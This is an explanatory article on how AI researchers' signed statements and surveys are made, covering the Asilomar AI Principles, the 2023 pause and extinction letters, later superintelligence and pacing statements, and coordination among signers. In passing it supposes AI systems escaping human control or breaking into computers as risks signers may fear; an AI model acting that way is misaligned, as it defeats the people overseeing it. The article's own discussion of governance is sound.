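# Statements of Principles and Researcher Surveys in AI Safety: How They Are Made, What They Find and What They Change

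## What statements and surveys of AI researchers are for

AI researchers can make their views known as a group by signing a statement or answering a survey. A statement is a short text published with a list of names under it. In a survey, someone asks many researchers the same questions and publishes the spread of answers. Both have become common since the 2010s, mostly to address when AI might match or exceed human ability, how badly that could go and what anyone should do about it. Headlines can report either one as a number of experts, but the two numbers mean different things.

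Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI about as capable as humans across most intellectual work. Each survey defines it a little differently, and the dates people give for it depend on the definition. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and to keep people able to notice and correct them when they don't. An extinction-level outcome includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose any control over what happens to them. The usual wording is "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes from a 2023 survey.

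Organisers settle a statement's wording first and then look for people who accept it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a text about slowing automated AI research, carries the signatures of 1,171 employees of leading AI companies. There is no record of how many of their colleagues read it and declined to sign, or how many never saw it, so the share who accepted it is unknown.

A signature also doesn't show a signatory's reasons or reservations. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the Asilomar AI Principles, a 2017 list of 23 principles for developing AI. One of them advises against strong assumptions about how capable AI can become. Weld agreed with it but added that "this principle bothers me", because he read it as implying that superhuman AI was close, a claim he thought distracted from job losses and terrorism. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit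 that organised the principles, published his comment in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), but the list of signatories doesn't record his objection. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) had to interview people who had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development to learn why they had done so. *Why They're Worried* reports a range of concerns, including job losses and people's attachment to simple chatbots.

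Survey organisers, by contrast, choose the people first, put the questions to all of them, and publish the noes and don't-knows as well as the yeses. But they usually don't publish names, so a minister who wants to know whether the head of a particular laboratory shares a worry won't find out from a survey. Surveys also leave people out, though less visibly. O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, invited 99,516 authors of AI papers in 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses.

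Statements don't always name their signers. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signers on its first day, and akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), who copied the public list that day, counted 267 anonymous ones.

Statements also differ in purpose. In a statement of principles, people endorse a view of how AI should be developed, while in a call for action they ask someone to take a specific step, such as pausing or prohibiting a kind of AI development.

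### Information, common knowledge and standing

Surveys are much better than statements for finding out what researchers think, but there is disagreement about what that information is good for. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues justify asking AI researchers for forecasts because they know the technology and have watched it develop, while granting that they are experts in AI research and not in forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that no one has a track record of predicting AGI in particular. It is therefore hard to tell whose probabilities to trust. O'Donovan and colleagues object to the forecasting question itself, because they think it treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in a science. They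 wanted to hear from working scientists whom a few prominent voices had drowned out, so they asked, among other things, what one thing worried each respondent most. Much of this disagreement goes away once describing the profession is separated from forecasting. Honest answers from a fair sample are enough to describe what researchers think, but a reliable forecast also requires respondents who can predict the future, which no sampling method can ensure.

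Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose six of the ten researchers in a department privately worry about where AI is heading, but each believes that nobody else does. All six keep quiet, which strengthens each one's belief. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) measured errors of this kind in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language. The survey asked people whether they agreed with each of about thirty claims, and then what share of their colleagues would agree. A large majority rejected the claim that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues accepted it. Because of such mistakes, a young researcher may drop a topic she thinks important, expecting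 reviewers to dismiss it. A published survey can correct these guesses. A signed statement can also help create common knowledge, because each signer sees the other names and knows that the others see hers. The organisers of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) listed creating common knowledge among their aims, along with making severe risks easier to talk about. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed it. Three years later, when he was chief scientist at Thinking Machines, he also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, because, he wrote, it "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination.

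A public statement can get a concern taken seriously because of who signs it. Warnings about superintelligence lacked that standing for a long time. Selman co-chaired a panel on AI's long-term future that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for the field, set up in 2008. He recalls in *Intelligence Explosion* that such warnings then came from outside AI and struck people as alarmist. Prominent signatories can change this quickly. Time reported that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, as did Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural network research. After that, it was hard to attribute the worry to people who did not understand the technology. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the Center for AI Safety, which organised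 the statement, went further and described the coalition as "establishing" extinction risk from AI as one of the world's most important problems. Signatures cannot establish that, because they show only that these people were willing to go on record, and whether they are right depends on arguments that do not fit in one sentence.

### From Asilomar in 1975 to 2026

Much of this is modeled on a precedent from biology. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some feared this could turn harmless microbes into dangerous ones. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg gathered seven scientists at MIT to discuss the hazards. In an open letter published in *Science* on 26 July, they called for a moratorium on the research until an international conference could assess the risks. Many scientists protested, but all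 of them observed it. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

The conference took place over three days in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers, officials and journalists. The participants concluded that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines, though some notable participants openly opposed this. The US National Institutes of Health and its counterparts abroad then issued the guidelines.

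In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) thought that the main gain had been the public's trust. The people raising the alarm had the most to lose from restrictions, and reporters, who made up more than a tenth of the participants, could watch them argue. Berg also acknowledged that the fears had not been borne out, since nobody had documented a hazard to public health after hundreds of millions of experiments. Asilomar is therefore a precedent for handling a worry under uncertainty, but poor evidence that worried experts tend to be right. Berg doubted that the model would work for later controversies, in which economic self-interest and conflicts over values had already hardened positions. That doubt largely applies to AI, since many prominent signers run or work for companies competing to build the systems they are worried about. The biologists had also stopped their own experiments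 first, and none of the AI texts that follow came with a similar halt.

The AAAI panel met at Asilomar in 2009, before AI researchers had produced a statement of principles. Deccan Herald reported that the location was chosen deliberately to echo the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes the panel's members as leading AI researchers who came together to reflect on what advances in machine intelligence would mean for society. Selman recalled a general feeling that the subject needed careful study but no urgent action. He said a good fraction of the field had changed its mind about five years later, mainly because machine perception had started to work.

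The Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers from universities and companies together with economists, lawyers and ethicists in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Unlike Berg, the institute kept the press out, and it let nobody share a talk without the speaker's permission, so that people would speak freely. Its account of the meeting, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), comes with an open letter and a list of research priorities. The institute held a sequel at Asilomar itself in January 2017, where the participants settled on the 23 principles. More than 1,500 people had signed them by the end of the month, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017).

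The two letters of 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT. In March, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Its early signers, who numbered more than 1,100 according to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*, included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The second letter, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, came out on 30 May. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but proposed no specific action.

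Later texts drew support from other groups. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. The Center for AI Safety soon reported over 50,000 signers. Trade unions, religious groups and campaign organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI.

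*Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026) was again signed by insiders, but a narrower group than before. The signers include chief executives and chief scientists, and their employers include leading companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The warnings in 2009, by contrast, had come from outside the field. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

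### The main surveys

Surveys also became more common over the same years. Grace and colleagues trace them back to 2009, and most of the early ones asked for forecasts. The list below starts in 2011. Years up to 2024 are when people responded, and later years are when the results were published.

- 2011: Sandberg and Bostrom
- 2012–13: Müller and Bostrom
- 2016: Etzioni; the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts
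- 2017: Walsh
- 2018: Gruetzemacher and colleagues; Anderson and colleagues
- 2019: Zhang and colleagues
- 2022: the second ESPAI; the NLP Community Metasurvey, run by Michael and colleagues
- 2023: the third ESPAI
- 2024: the University College London survey, run by O’Donovan and colleagues
- 2025: Bao and colleagues; AAAI's survey of its members; the Pew Research Center's survey of AI experts and the public; the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), for which the Forecasting Research Institute questions the same people repeatedly
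- 2026: *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, in which experts give their ratings over several rounds; and the survey of AI researchers covered in November by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*

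## How the Asilomar AI Principles were drafted and voted on

The Future of Life Institute chose the Asilomar AI Principles by surveying the people at its January 2017 conference about which proposed principles they supported. It kept those with at least 90% support, then opened the list for anyone to sign. Most signatories therefore endorsed wording that a much smaller group had settled.

### From the first list to the final vote

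The conference was meant to find out whether the field shared a vision for AI and, if so, what it was. According to the Future of Life Institute, the organisers began by reading existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI. They made a long list of views on how to manage the technology, then reduced it to a set of principles by looking for overlaps and simplifying. Stanford University, the White House and the engineering association IEEE had already published proposals. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended the conference, thought the field needed someone to consolidate these. He told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that he signed the principles because the institute had done "something like a meta-analysis" of the earlier work.

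The organisers chose the initial list of principles. Before the meeting, they surveyed the attendees for suggested improvements and additions, and revised the list significantly in response.

The conference ran from 5 to 8 January. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists just over 150 attendees. The biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) show that they came from varied professions. Sam Altman attended as president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Dario Amodei as a research scientist at OpenAI. Other attendees included economists, lawyers, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and a United Nations adviser who had previously worked for the international chemical weapons watchdog.

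Small breakout groups went through the revised list, improving some principles and adding several new ones. In several cases they produced rival versions of the same principle. The schedule had two breakout sessions of two hours each, which allowed at most about ten minutes per principle. Finally, the organisers surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who attended, described a less orderly process in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017). He thought most of the proposals were "generic platitudes", such as that everybody should benefit from AI, and found it hilarious to watch brilliant people debate them. At Alexander's table, a Harvard philosophy professor calmly led the group to answers that seemed obviously correct in hindsight. Friends at other tables told him that some people rolled their eyes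 at the project while others became very invested in it, and his girlfriend reported tables where people all but came to blows. Since people don't usually fight over platitudes, either the wording mattered more than Alexander thought or the groups were arguing about disagreements that the final wording would hide.

### What the 23 principles contain

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) come in three groups. The five under "Research Issues" cover the goal and funding of research, the link between researchers and policymakers, trust among developers, and races in which teams might cut corners on safety. The thirteen under "Ethics and Values" cover safety, explanations for harm and for court decisions that involve AI, responsibility, privacy, the sharing of benefits, human control, and an arms race in autonomous weapons. The five under "Longer-term Issues" concern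 AI far more capable than anything that existed in 2017.

Under the research funding principle, investment in AI "should be accompanied by funding for research on ensuring its beneficial use". It continues the theme of the institute's 2015 letter on research priorities. The principle includes four sample questions, about how to make systems robust, spread the gains from automation, update the law, and choose the values and legal status AI should have. It doesn't specify an amount or who should pay.

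Under the Value Alignment principle, designers should build highly autonomous systems so that their "goals and behaviors can be assured to align with human values". Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, explained the concern behind it to the Future of Life Institute. She expected robots to optimise whatever people tell them to rather than revolt, so people need to ask for the right thing. Francesca Rossi of IBM wanted the principle to also cover systems that only advise a human decision-maker. Their comments leave open whose values should count when people disagree.

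Capability Caution is the principle that "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", because researchers have no consensus about them. It is less neutral than it sounds, since the list includes this warning against assuming that AI will stop short of some level but none against assuming that AI will reach that level soon.

Recursive self-improvement means AI that improves itself, then uses the improvement to improve itself further. Under the Asilomar principle on this, systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly make them better or more numerous "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". The wording is among the firmest on the list, since most of the other principles use "should" instead of "must". But the principle still permits such systems, and it doesn't define the controls.

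The last principle, common good, is the only one that mentions superintelligence by name. Under it, people should develop superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and for everyone's benefit "rather than one state or organization". Lin called this perhaps the most ambitious principle and thought the hard part would be working out which ideals people share. The principle also assumes that building superintelligence can be acceptable, while the institute's own 2025 statement is much more restrictive on that question.

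### What a 90% threshold does

With a little over 150 voters, sixteen people can block a principle by withholding their support. This keeps anything a sizeable minority rejects off the list, but it also favours vague wording.

In an invented example, one breakout group proposes that no company may release an advanced AI system until outside inspectors have tested it. Another proposes that companies should test advanced AI systems appropriately before release. Out of 150 people, 123 (82%) support the strong version and 141 (94%) support the vague one. Only the vague version makes the final list. It gets more support because "appropriately" suits both the people who want inspectors and the people who would leave testing to the company. Readers of the list can't tell from it that 82% of participants were ready to require inspections.

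The institute's account includes neither the scores nor the losing versions, so readers can't tell how often this happened. But some of the surviving wording is the kind that such a rule favors. For example, one principle is that AI systems should be safe, and verifiably so "where applicable and feasible".

The rule also makes it easier to block an idea than to add one. Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher whom the institute had invited to its 2015 meeting but not to this one, wanted developers to disclose the purpose and inner workings of all advanced AI. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), he pointed out that the two transparency principles cover only harm and court decisions. He believed that he or either of two like-minded colleagues could have argued for a stronger principle at the conference. Perhaps they could have got it onto the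 ballot, but sixteen people worried about trade secrets could still have kept it off the list.

In 2025, participants at a summit marking fifty years since the original Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA drafted proposals on governing biotechnology, using a much lower threshold for acceptance than the 2017 AI principles. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* gives the threshold as 10% of attendees, and 27 proposals met it. Two contradictory proposals can both be accepted at that level, so the collection shows the range of opinion among attendees, while the 2017 list shows only where opinions overlapped.

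The 90% threshold applied to each principle separately, so the share of attendees who supported all 23 may have been lower. If every principle had received exactly 90% support and the objections had been spread at random, only about 9% of attendees would have supported the whole list. In practice, the same sceptics probably objected to several principles, which would make the true share higher.

People can also support the same sentence for incompatible reasons. Dan Weld accepted the principle on capability caution but disliked its implication that superhuman AI was close. He had the same difficulty with the principle on planning for catastrophic and existential risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*. "How could I disagree?" he asked, but he did not accept its implied premise that AI was reasonably likely to threaten humanity's existence. He said many of the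 principles applied equally to pesticides, so writing "AI" into them suggested AI was the greater worry. He was "a little bit torn" about signing, but did so because he thought the spirit of the list was right.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, signed too. He read capability caution as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare for that, much as cryptographers plan for the worst case. Bart Selman, one of the organisers, told the Future of Life Institute that he found the principle reasonable given the wide spectrum of opinion in the field. Weld and Yampolskiy would fund quite different research, but their signatures count equally as support for the principle.

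Alexander noticed something similar about the conference as a whole. One speaker told of a postdoc who hid his interest in AI safety from his professor, then discovered that the professor was hiding the same interest from everyone else. Hearing eminent people call for an end to the taboo on the subject, and hearing the applause, could stop such secrecy. But Alexander joked on Slate Star Codex that the conference created common knowledge of agreement "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

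### Who signed afterwards

By the time Gizmodo reported on the principles in early 2017, nearly 2,300 people had endorsed them, including 880 AI and robotics researchers. The total has since reached 5,720, which the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* divides into 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others. The number of researchers has doubled, but their share has fallen from about 38% to 31%. The researchers who signed outnumber the people at the conference by more than ten to one, so the great majority of them had no part in the vote. Signatories endorsed the list as a whole, and Hibbard refused to sign because he thought it would mean accepting the lack of a strong transparency principle.

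### Objections and replies

Critics have objected to how the Future of Life Institute chose the people who wrote the principles. The institute describes its conferences as "invite-only" on its *Asilomar AI Principles* page. Blue and Hogan (2024) argue in *Getting democracy wrong* that outsiders could read the results but had no say in the agenda or wording, and that people with a financial stake in AI led the process. They also accuse the institute of promoting longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a leading moral priority, at the expense of people whom AI already harms.

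Some of their evidence is wrong. They put attendance at over 1,000, and they name Meredith Whittaker among the critical scholars who were missing, but she is on the attendee list in Conn. So is Kate Crawford, another critic of the industry, who spoke on a panel about law. The programme also went beyond superintelligence, with an afternoon on jobs and the economy and a morning on law and ethics. But the other scholars they name, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, are absent from the list. Two attendees also noticed gaps. Weld wanted more discussion of nearer-term problems, such as getting AI systems to explain their decisions, and Alexander reported that most attendees were American or European, with few contacts among Chinese or Russian researchers.

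Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Gizmodo that the aim was to involve a very diverse group while grounding the process in the knowledge of the people who build AI. That knowledge is a good reason to include developers when judging whether a safety measure would work, but a weaker one for principles about dignity or the sharing of wealth, on which they have no special expertise. Lin recalled that people at Asilomar talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but little about what those values are. The institute opened a public forum after publication, with *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* as its entry page, but the wording was already final.

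Critics and signers come closest to agreeing that the principles are vague. Garbowski (2017), in *A Critical Analysis of the Asilomar AI Principles*, objects that the list does not define "beneficial" and "common good", ideas philosophers have long argued over, and that it names no system of values that could settle their meaning. Blue and Hogan point out that the privacy principle covers the data people generate but not the data others collect about them.

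Lin's example was the word "commensurate", in the principle that efforts to reduce a risk should be commensurate with its expected impact. People can vote for that wording while disagreeing about how much effort a risk deserves. Lin imagined a catastrophe that would affect everyone on Earth but had a 0.000001% chance of happening. Its probability is so low that it hardly seems to deserve attention, yet the possible damage would put it ahead of almost everything else. If it would kill all eight billion people alive, multiplying the deaths by the probability gives 80 expected deaths, which calls for a modest effort. Counting the future generations who would never be born could make that figure enormously larger.

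Aguirre defended the vagueness of "beneficial intelligence" as an advantage at such an early stage, saying "We hope people will interpret it in many ways". He cared most that developers think about the consequences of their tools at all. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers had likewise hoped that the list would provide material for "vigorous discussion" and "aspirational goals". This defence is fair when people use the list to start discussions, but weaker when they cite it as proof of agreement, as the institute itself did in its 2023 letter calling for a pause. Blue and Hogan note that the letter described the principles as "widely-endorsed" and quoted the one on planning for advanced AI. A California resolution, available from LegiScan, also recites the principles in full.

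Finally, developers face no penalty for ignoring the principles, which, as Gizmodo pointed out, came with no means of enforcement and no procedure for updating them. Garbowski wanted codes backed by effective supervision. Hibbard doubted that the public could rely on developers' good faith and cited the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which a respectable company hid its cheating in secret software. Weld thought the principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons lacked any "operational form", because each side could insist that only the other was racing.

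The usual reply is that norms influence people even without legal force. In *Susan Schneider Interview* (Conn, 2017), the philosopher Susan Schneider conceded that some organisations and governments would not follow the principles, but still thought it important to set them out. Lin gave the example of the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which the United States had not signed but, he said, complied with anyway because breaking such a strong norm would be too politically damaging.

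Norms against landmines are easier to enforce because a landmine is a definite object, and other countries can condemn a government that lays one. It is much harder to condemn a laboratory for "corner-cutting on safety standards" when nobody has agreed what the standards are. The vague wording that helped the principles pass the 90% threshold also makes them hard to enforce through public disapproval. Lin also saw the lack of a defined AI profession as an obstacle. Doctors and lawyers need a licence, so their professions can hold them to a code of ethics, but anyone who can write code can work on AI. He still considered norms "much better than nothing", but told Conn to expect "a rough ride" if they were the main line of defence.

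## How the wording of a statement decides who signs it

The participants at Asilomar could change the wording before they voted on it, but the people who signed the pause letter in March 2023 could not. The Future of Life Institute wrote the letter, then approached hundreds of leading researchers and people in industry weeks before publication, according to Struckman and Kupiec. Organisers who work this way have to guess which words people will accept, and a more detailed text usually gets fewer signers.

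The table compares five statements from 2023 to 2026. Lengths exclude footnotes and organisers' introductions, and are approximate for the longer texts. The totals for the pause letter and the superintelligence statement come from the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), and Complex's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Warn* gives the figure for the extinction statement on its release. Frontier companies are those that build the most capable AI models.

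| Statement | Date | Length | What the signers ask, and of whom | Whom the organisers invited | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | 590 words | AI labs should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months; if they don't, governments should step in | Hundreds of experts, then anyone | 31,810 |
| Extinction statement | May 2023 | 22 words | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority; nobody in particular has to act | AI scientists and other notable figures | More than 300 at release |
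| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | 30 words | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold; no government or body named | Prominent people, then anyone | 134,015 |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | March 2026 | 850 words, with 33 principles | Rules for AI companies and their products, from off-switches to criminal penalties | Organisations and prominent individuals | 908 people and 313 organisations |
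| Pacing the Frontier | July 2026 | 157 words | The US government should support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development | Employees of frontier AI companies | 1,171 |

The totals don't reliably show which text is most popular, because the organisers invited such different groups to sign. Anyone can sign the superintelligence statement. When it had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The lists also overlap. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, signed the first four statements, so adding up the totals would count each of them four times.

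### What each added clause costs

Suppose 1,000 researchers agree that advanced AI could do serious harm. All 1,000 could sign a statement that says only that. If the organiser adds that the harm might include human extinction, 200 drop out because they worry about propaganda and lost jobs instead. If the organiser also asks for a six-month pause, another 300 drop out, some because they think six months is too short to achieve anything and others because they expect foreign rivals to carry on. The statement now has 500 possible signers, though nobody has changed their mind about whether AI is dangerous.

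People had many such grounds for refusing to sign the pause letter. Its stated reasons for a pause ranged from propaganda to "nonhuman minds" that might replace us. Besides the pause, the signers called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated material, liability for harm and public money for safety research. They also wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to write shared protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A safety researcher who thought nobody knew how to write such protocols had a reason not to sign, even if she badly wanted a pause.

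Meyer (2023) reports in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not sign the pause letter and complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". His complaint was fair, because the Future of Life Institute described the pause in two different ways. The letter covers systems "more powerful than GPT-4", but the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the date on the letter, applies the pause to models "larger than GPT-4", and a smaller model can be more powerful than a larger one.

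Two months later, Altman signed the extinction statement. So did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who also hadn't signed the pause letter. This is the closest thing to a test of the trade-off, since the same people could respond to two texts about the same technology, but it is an imperfect one because a different organisation was asking and the public debate had changed in between. But Meyer noticed that Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, the most famous names on the pause letter, were missing from the new list.

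A demand also restricts some signers more than others. A pause would have stopped OpenAI from training a successor to GPT-4. Fortune (2023) lists Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, among the early signers of the pause letter, but the pause would not have affected the image generator his company was known for helping to create.

Cutting clauses also draws objections. Hibbard had refused to sign the Asilomar principles because they contained too little, and critics of the extinction statement objected that it left out the harms AI was already doing. But people who want a stronger text can often accept a weak one as a first step, whereas those who reject one demand can't easily sign only the rest.

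### What 22 words leave out

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Fortune that the extinction statement was so short because the main message can get lost in a longer text and "people might object to small details". He also left out policies, and hoped the statement would prompt more thought about which ones could reduce the risk. The stated aim in the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, was to bring the subject further into the "overton window", the range of ideas considered acceptable in public discussion.

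The sentence does not specify how AI might cause extinction. One signer may be thinking of terrorists who use AI to design a virus, and another of an AI system that escapes human control. Restricting what chatbots will explain about viruses would help with the first danger and do little about the second.

The extinction statement also gives no probability, so people who put the chance at 50% and people who put it at 0.1% could both sign it. James Koppel, a software researcher who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build more powerful AI. Journalists who report that hundreds of experts fear extinction can't tell from the list of signatories how strongly any of them fears it.

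The sentence also doesn't commit anyone to a remedy. A signer could campaign for a ban, pay for safety research, or build powerful AI herself, believing she would be more careful than her competitors. Meyer suspected that this attracted the heads of AI companies, since they could talk up the power of their technology without accepting any limit on what they did next. That may be unfair to some of them, but their signatures can't settle the matter, because signing committed them to so little.

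Organisers can put some of what they leave out of a statement next to it. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) notes that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute put a paragraph of context above its superintelligence statement, listing dangers from economic obsolescence to extinction. Its answers to questions about the pause letter came with a disclaimer that they did not necessarily reflect the signers' views. This lets organisers explain themselves without giving signers more to object to. But a reader who sees the explanation and the names on one page may well assume that the signers endorsed the explanation too.

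### Conditions, workshops and a request to prepare

The superintelligence statement is almost as short as the extinction statement, but its signers take a position on policy. They want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done "safely and controllably".

The conditions make the demand acceptable to people who disagree about superintelligence itself. In Hardin's (2026) press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. In the same release, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary. Russell can sign because the prohibition could end, and this possibility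 need not deter Moore, who may expect it to be permanent.

Each condition also gives people another reason not to sign. A researcher who thinks proof of safety should be enough won't want to give the public a veto, and the text has no test for when a consensus is broad or buy-in is strong. The press release names no executive of a leading AI company among the signers. Many of these companies say their goal is to build superintelligence, so an executive who signed would be opposing the company's plan.

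The Pro-Human AI Declaration seems to be an exception to the rule that longer texts get narrower support. Its endorsers include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, along with teachers' and actors' unions and a congress of Christian leaders. According to Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, the coalition wrote it over several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. People who help write a text can remove what they couldn't sign and add what matters to them. The declaration includes both a principle on protecting family and faith communities and one on sharing the wealth that AI creates.

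*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* repeats the 2025 statement's demand about superintelligence but changes one word, so that scientists need only agree that it "can" be done safely, rather than that it "will" be. A convincing safety method might satisfy the later version, but the earlier one also requires confidence that companies would use it.

Some reservations remained even after joint drafting. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, supported only "the spirit of the Principles". It attached its own statement with eight policies on labour rights and related matters, and warned against conceding that the adoption of AI is inevitable.

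The organisers of Pacing the Frontier got chief scientists of rival laboratories to sign by asking for very little, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The statement asks for preparations that would make it possible to slow AI development later, so signers don't have to believe it should slow now. It uses "pace" where earlier campaigners wrote "pause", and it doesn't spell out how bad the dangers could be. Mowshowitz thought any more explicit version would have lost signers.

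The request also suited people who worry about competition. A company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals (Fortune, 2026), so the signers asked the government for something their employers couldn't provide themselves. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who opposes stopping AI development, gave this as the reason the letter was the first of its kind to seem "meaningfully reasonable".

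Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the organisers had conceded too much to get these signatures. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces his clause-by-clause comments on the blog thezvi. Soares argued that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean present problems, such as AI models breaking into other companies' computers, while signers could privately mean machines displacing humanity. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but he believed the word "stop" would have driven many signers away. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* describes the request as "vague".

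Soares's complaint matters most to readers who want to know what the signers fear. It matters less to a government deciding whether to fund research on verification, because people with quite different fears have all asked for that research.

### Why nobody wants to go first

Organisers also have to deal with the risks of speaking out. Geoffrey Hinton held back from criticising any company while he worked for Google, according to Meyer. Speaking out is much riskier for the first employee, who may damage her career, than for the hundredth.

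Suppose five researchers at one company all think AI development should slow down. Ana and Ben would each say so publicly if at least one other person did. Chloe would need two others, Dev three and Emi four. If all five spoke, everyone's condition would be met, but nobody is willing to go first, so they all keep quiet.

Now suppose each of them privately receives a survey showing that all five are worried. Ana learns that Ben shares her view, but she doesn't know whether he has read the survey. He will speak only if he expects someone else to, so she has to guess whether he expects her to speak. If their manager reads the results aloud at a meeting, everyone can see that the others have heard them, and the worry becomes common knowledge. Ana and Ben can then speak together, but each may still wait for the other.

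An organiser can get them past this point by asking each person privately for a signature and promising to publish nothing unless at least three people sign. Ana can then sign without predicting what anyone else will do, because her name will appear only if at least two others sign. Ben and Chloe can sign for the same reason, and the three names are published together. Dev was waiting for three names, so he adds his own, which gives Emi the four she needs.

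If Dev had needed four others to sign first instead of three, the list would have stopped at three names, with Dev and Emi each waiting for the other, even though all five agreed with the statement. The length of a list therefore depends on how many others people want to see sign first, as well as on what they believe.

In practice, organisers may not promise a minimum number of signatures, but gathering hundreds of names before publication has much the same effect. Outsiders cannot tell who signed first, and a nervous signer can find out beforehand which eminent people will be listed with her, though she has to trust the organiser not to leak the list.

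Releasing the names together doesn't remove every risk of signing publicly. Nearly a quarter of the first-day signers of Pacing the Frontier stayed anonymous, although the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI had signed under their own names. Anonymous signatures add to the total, but a worried employee can't use them to find out which of her colleagues to talk to.

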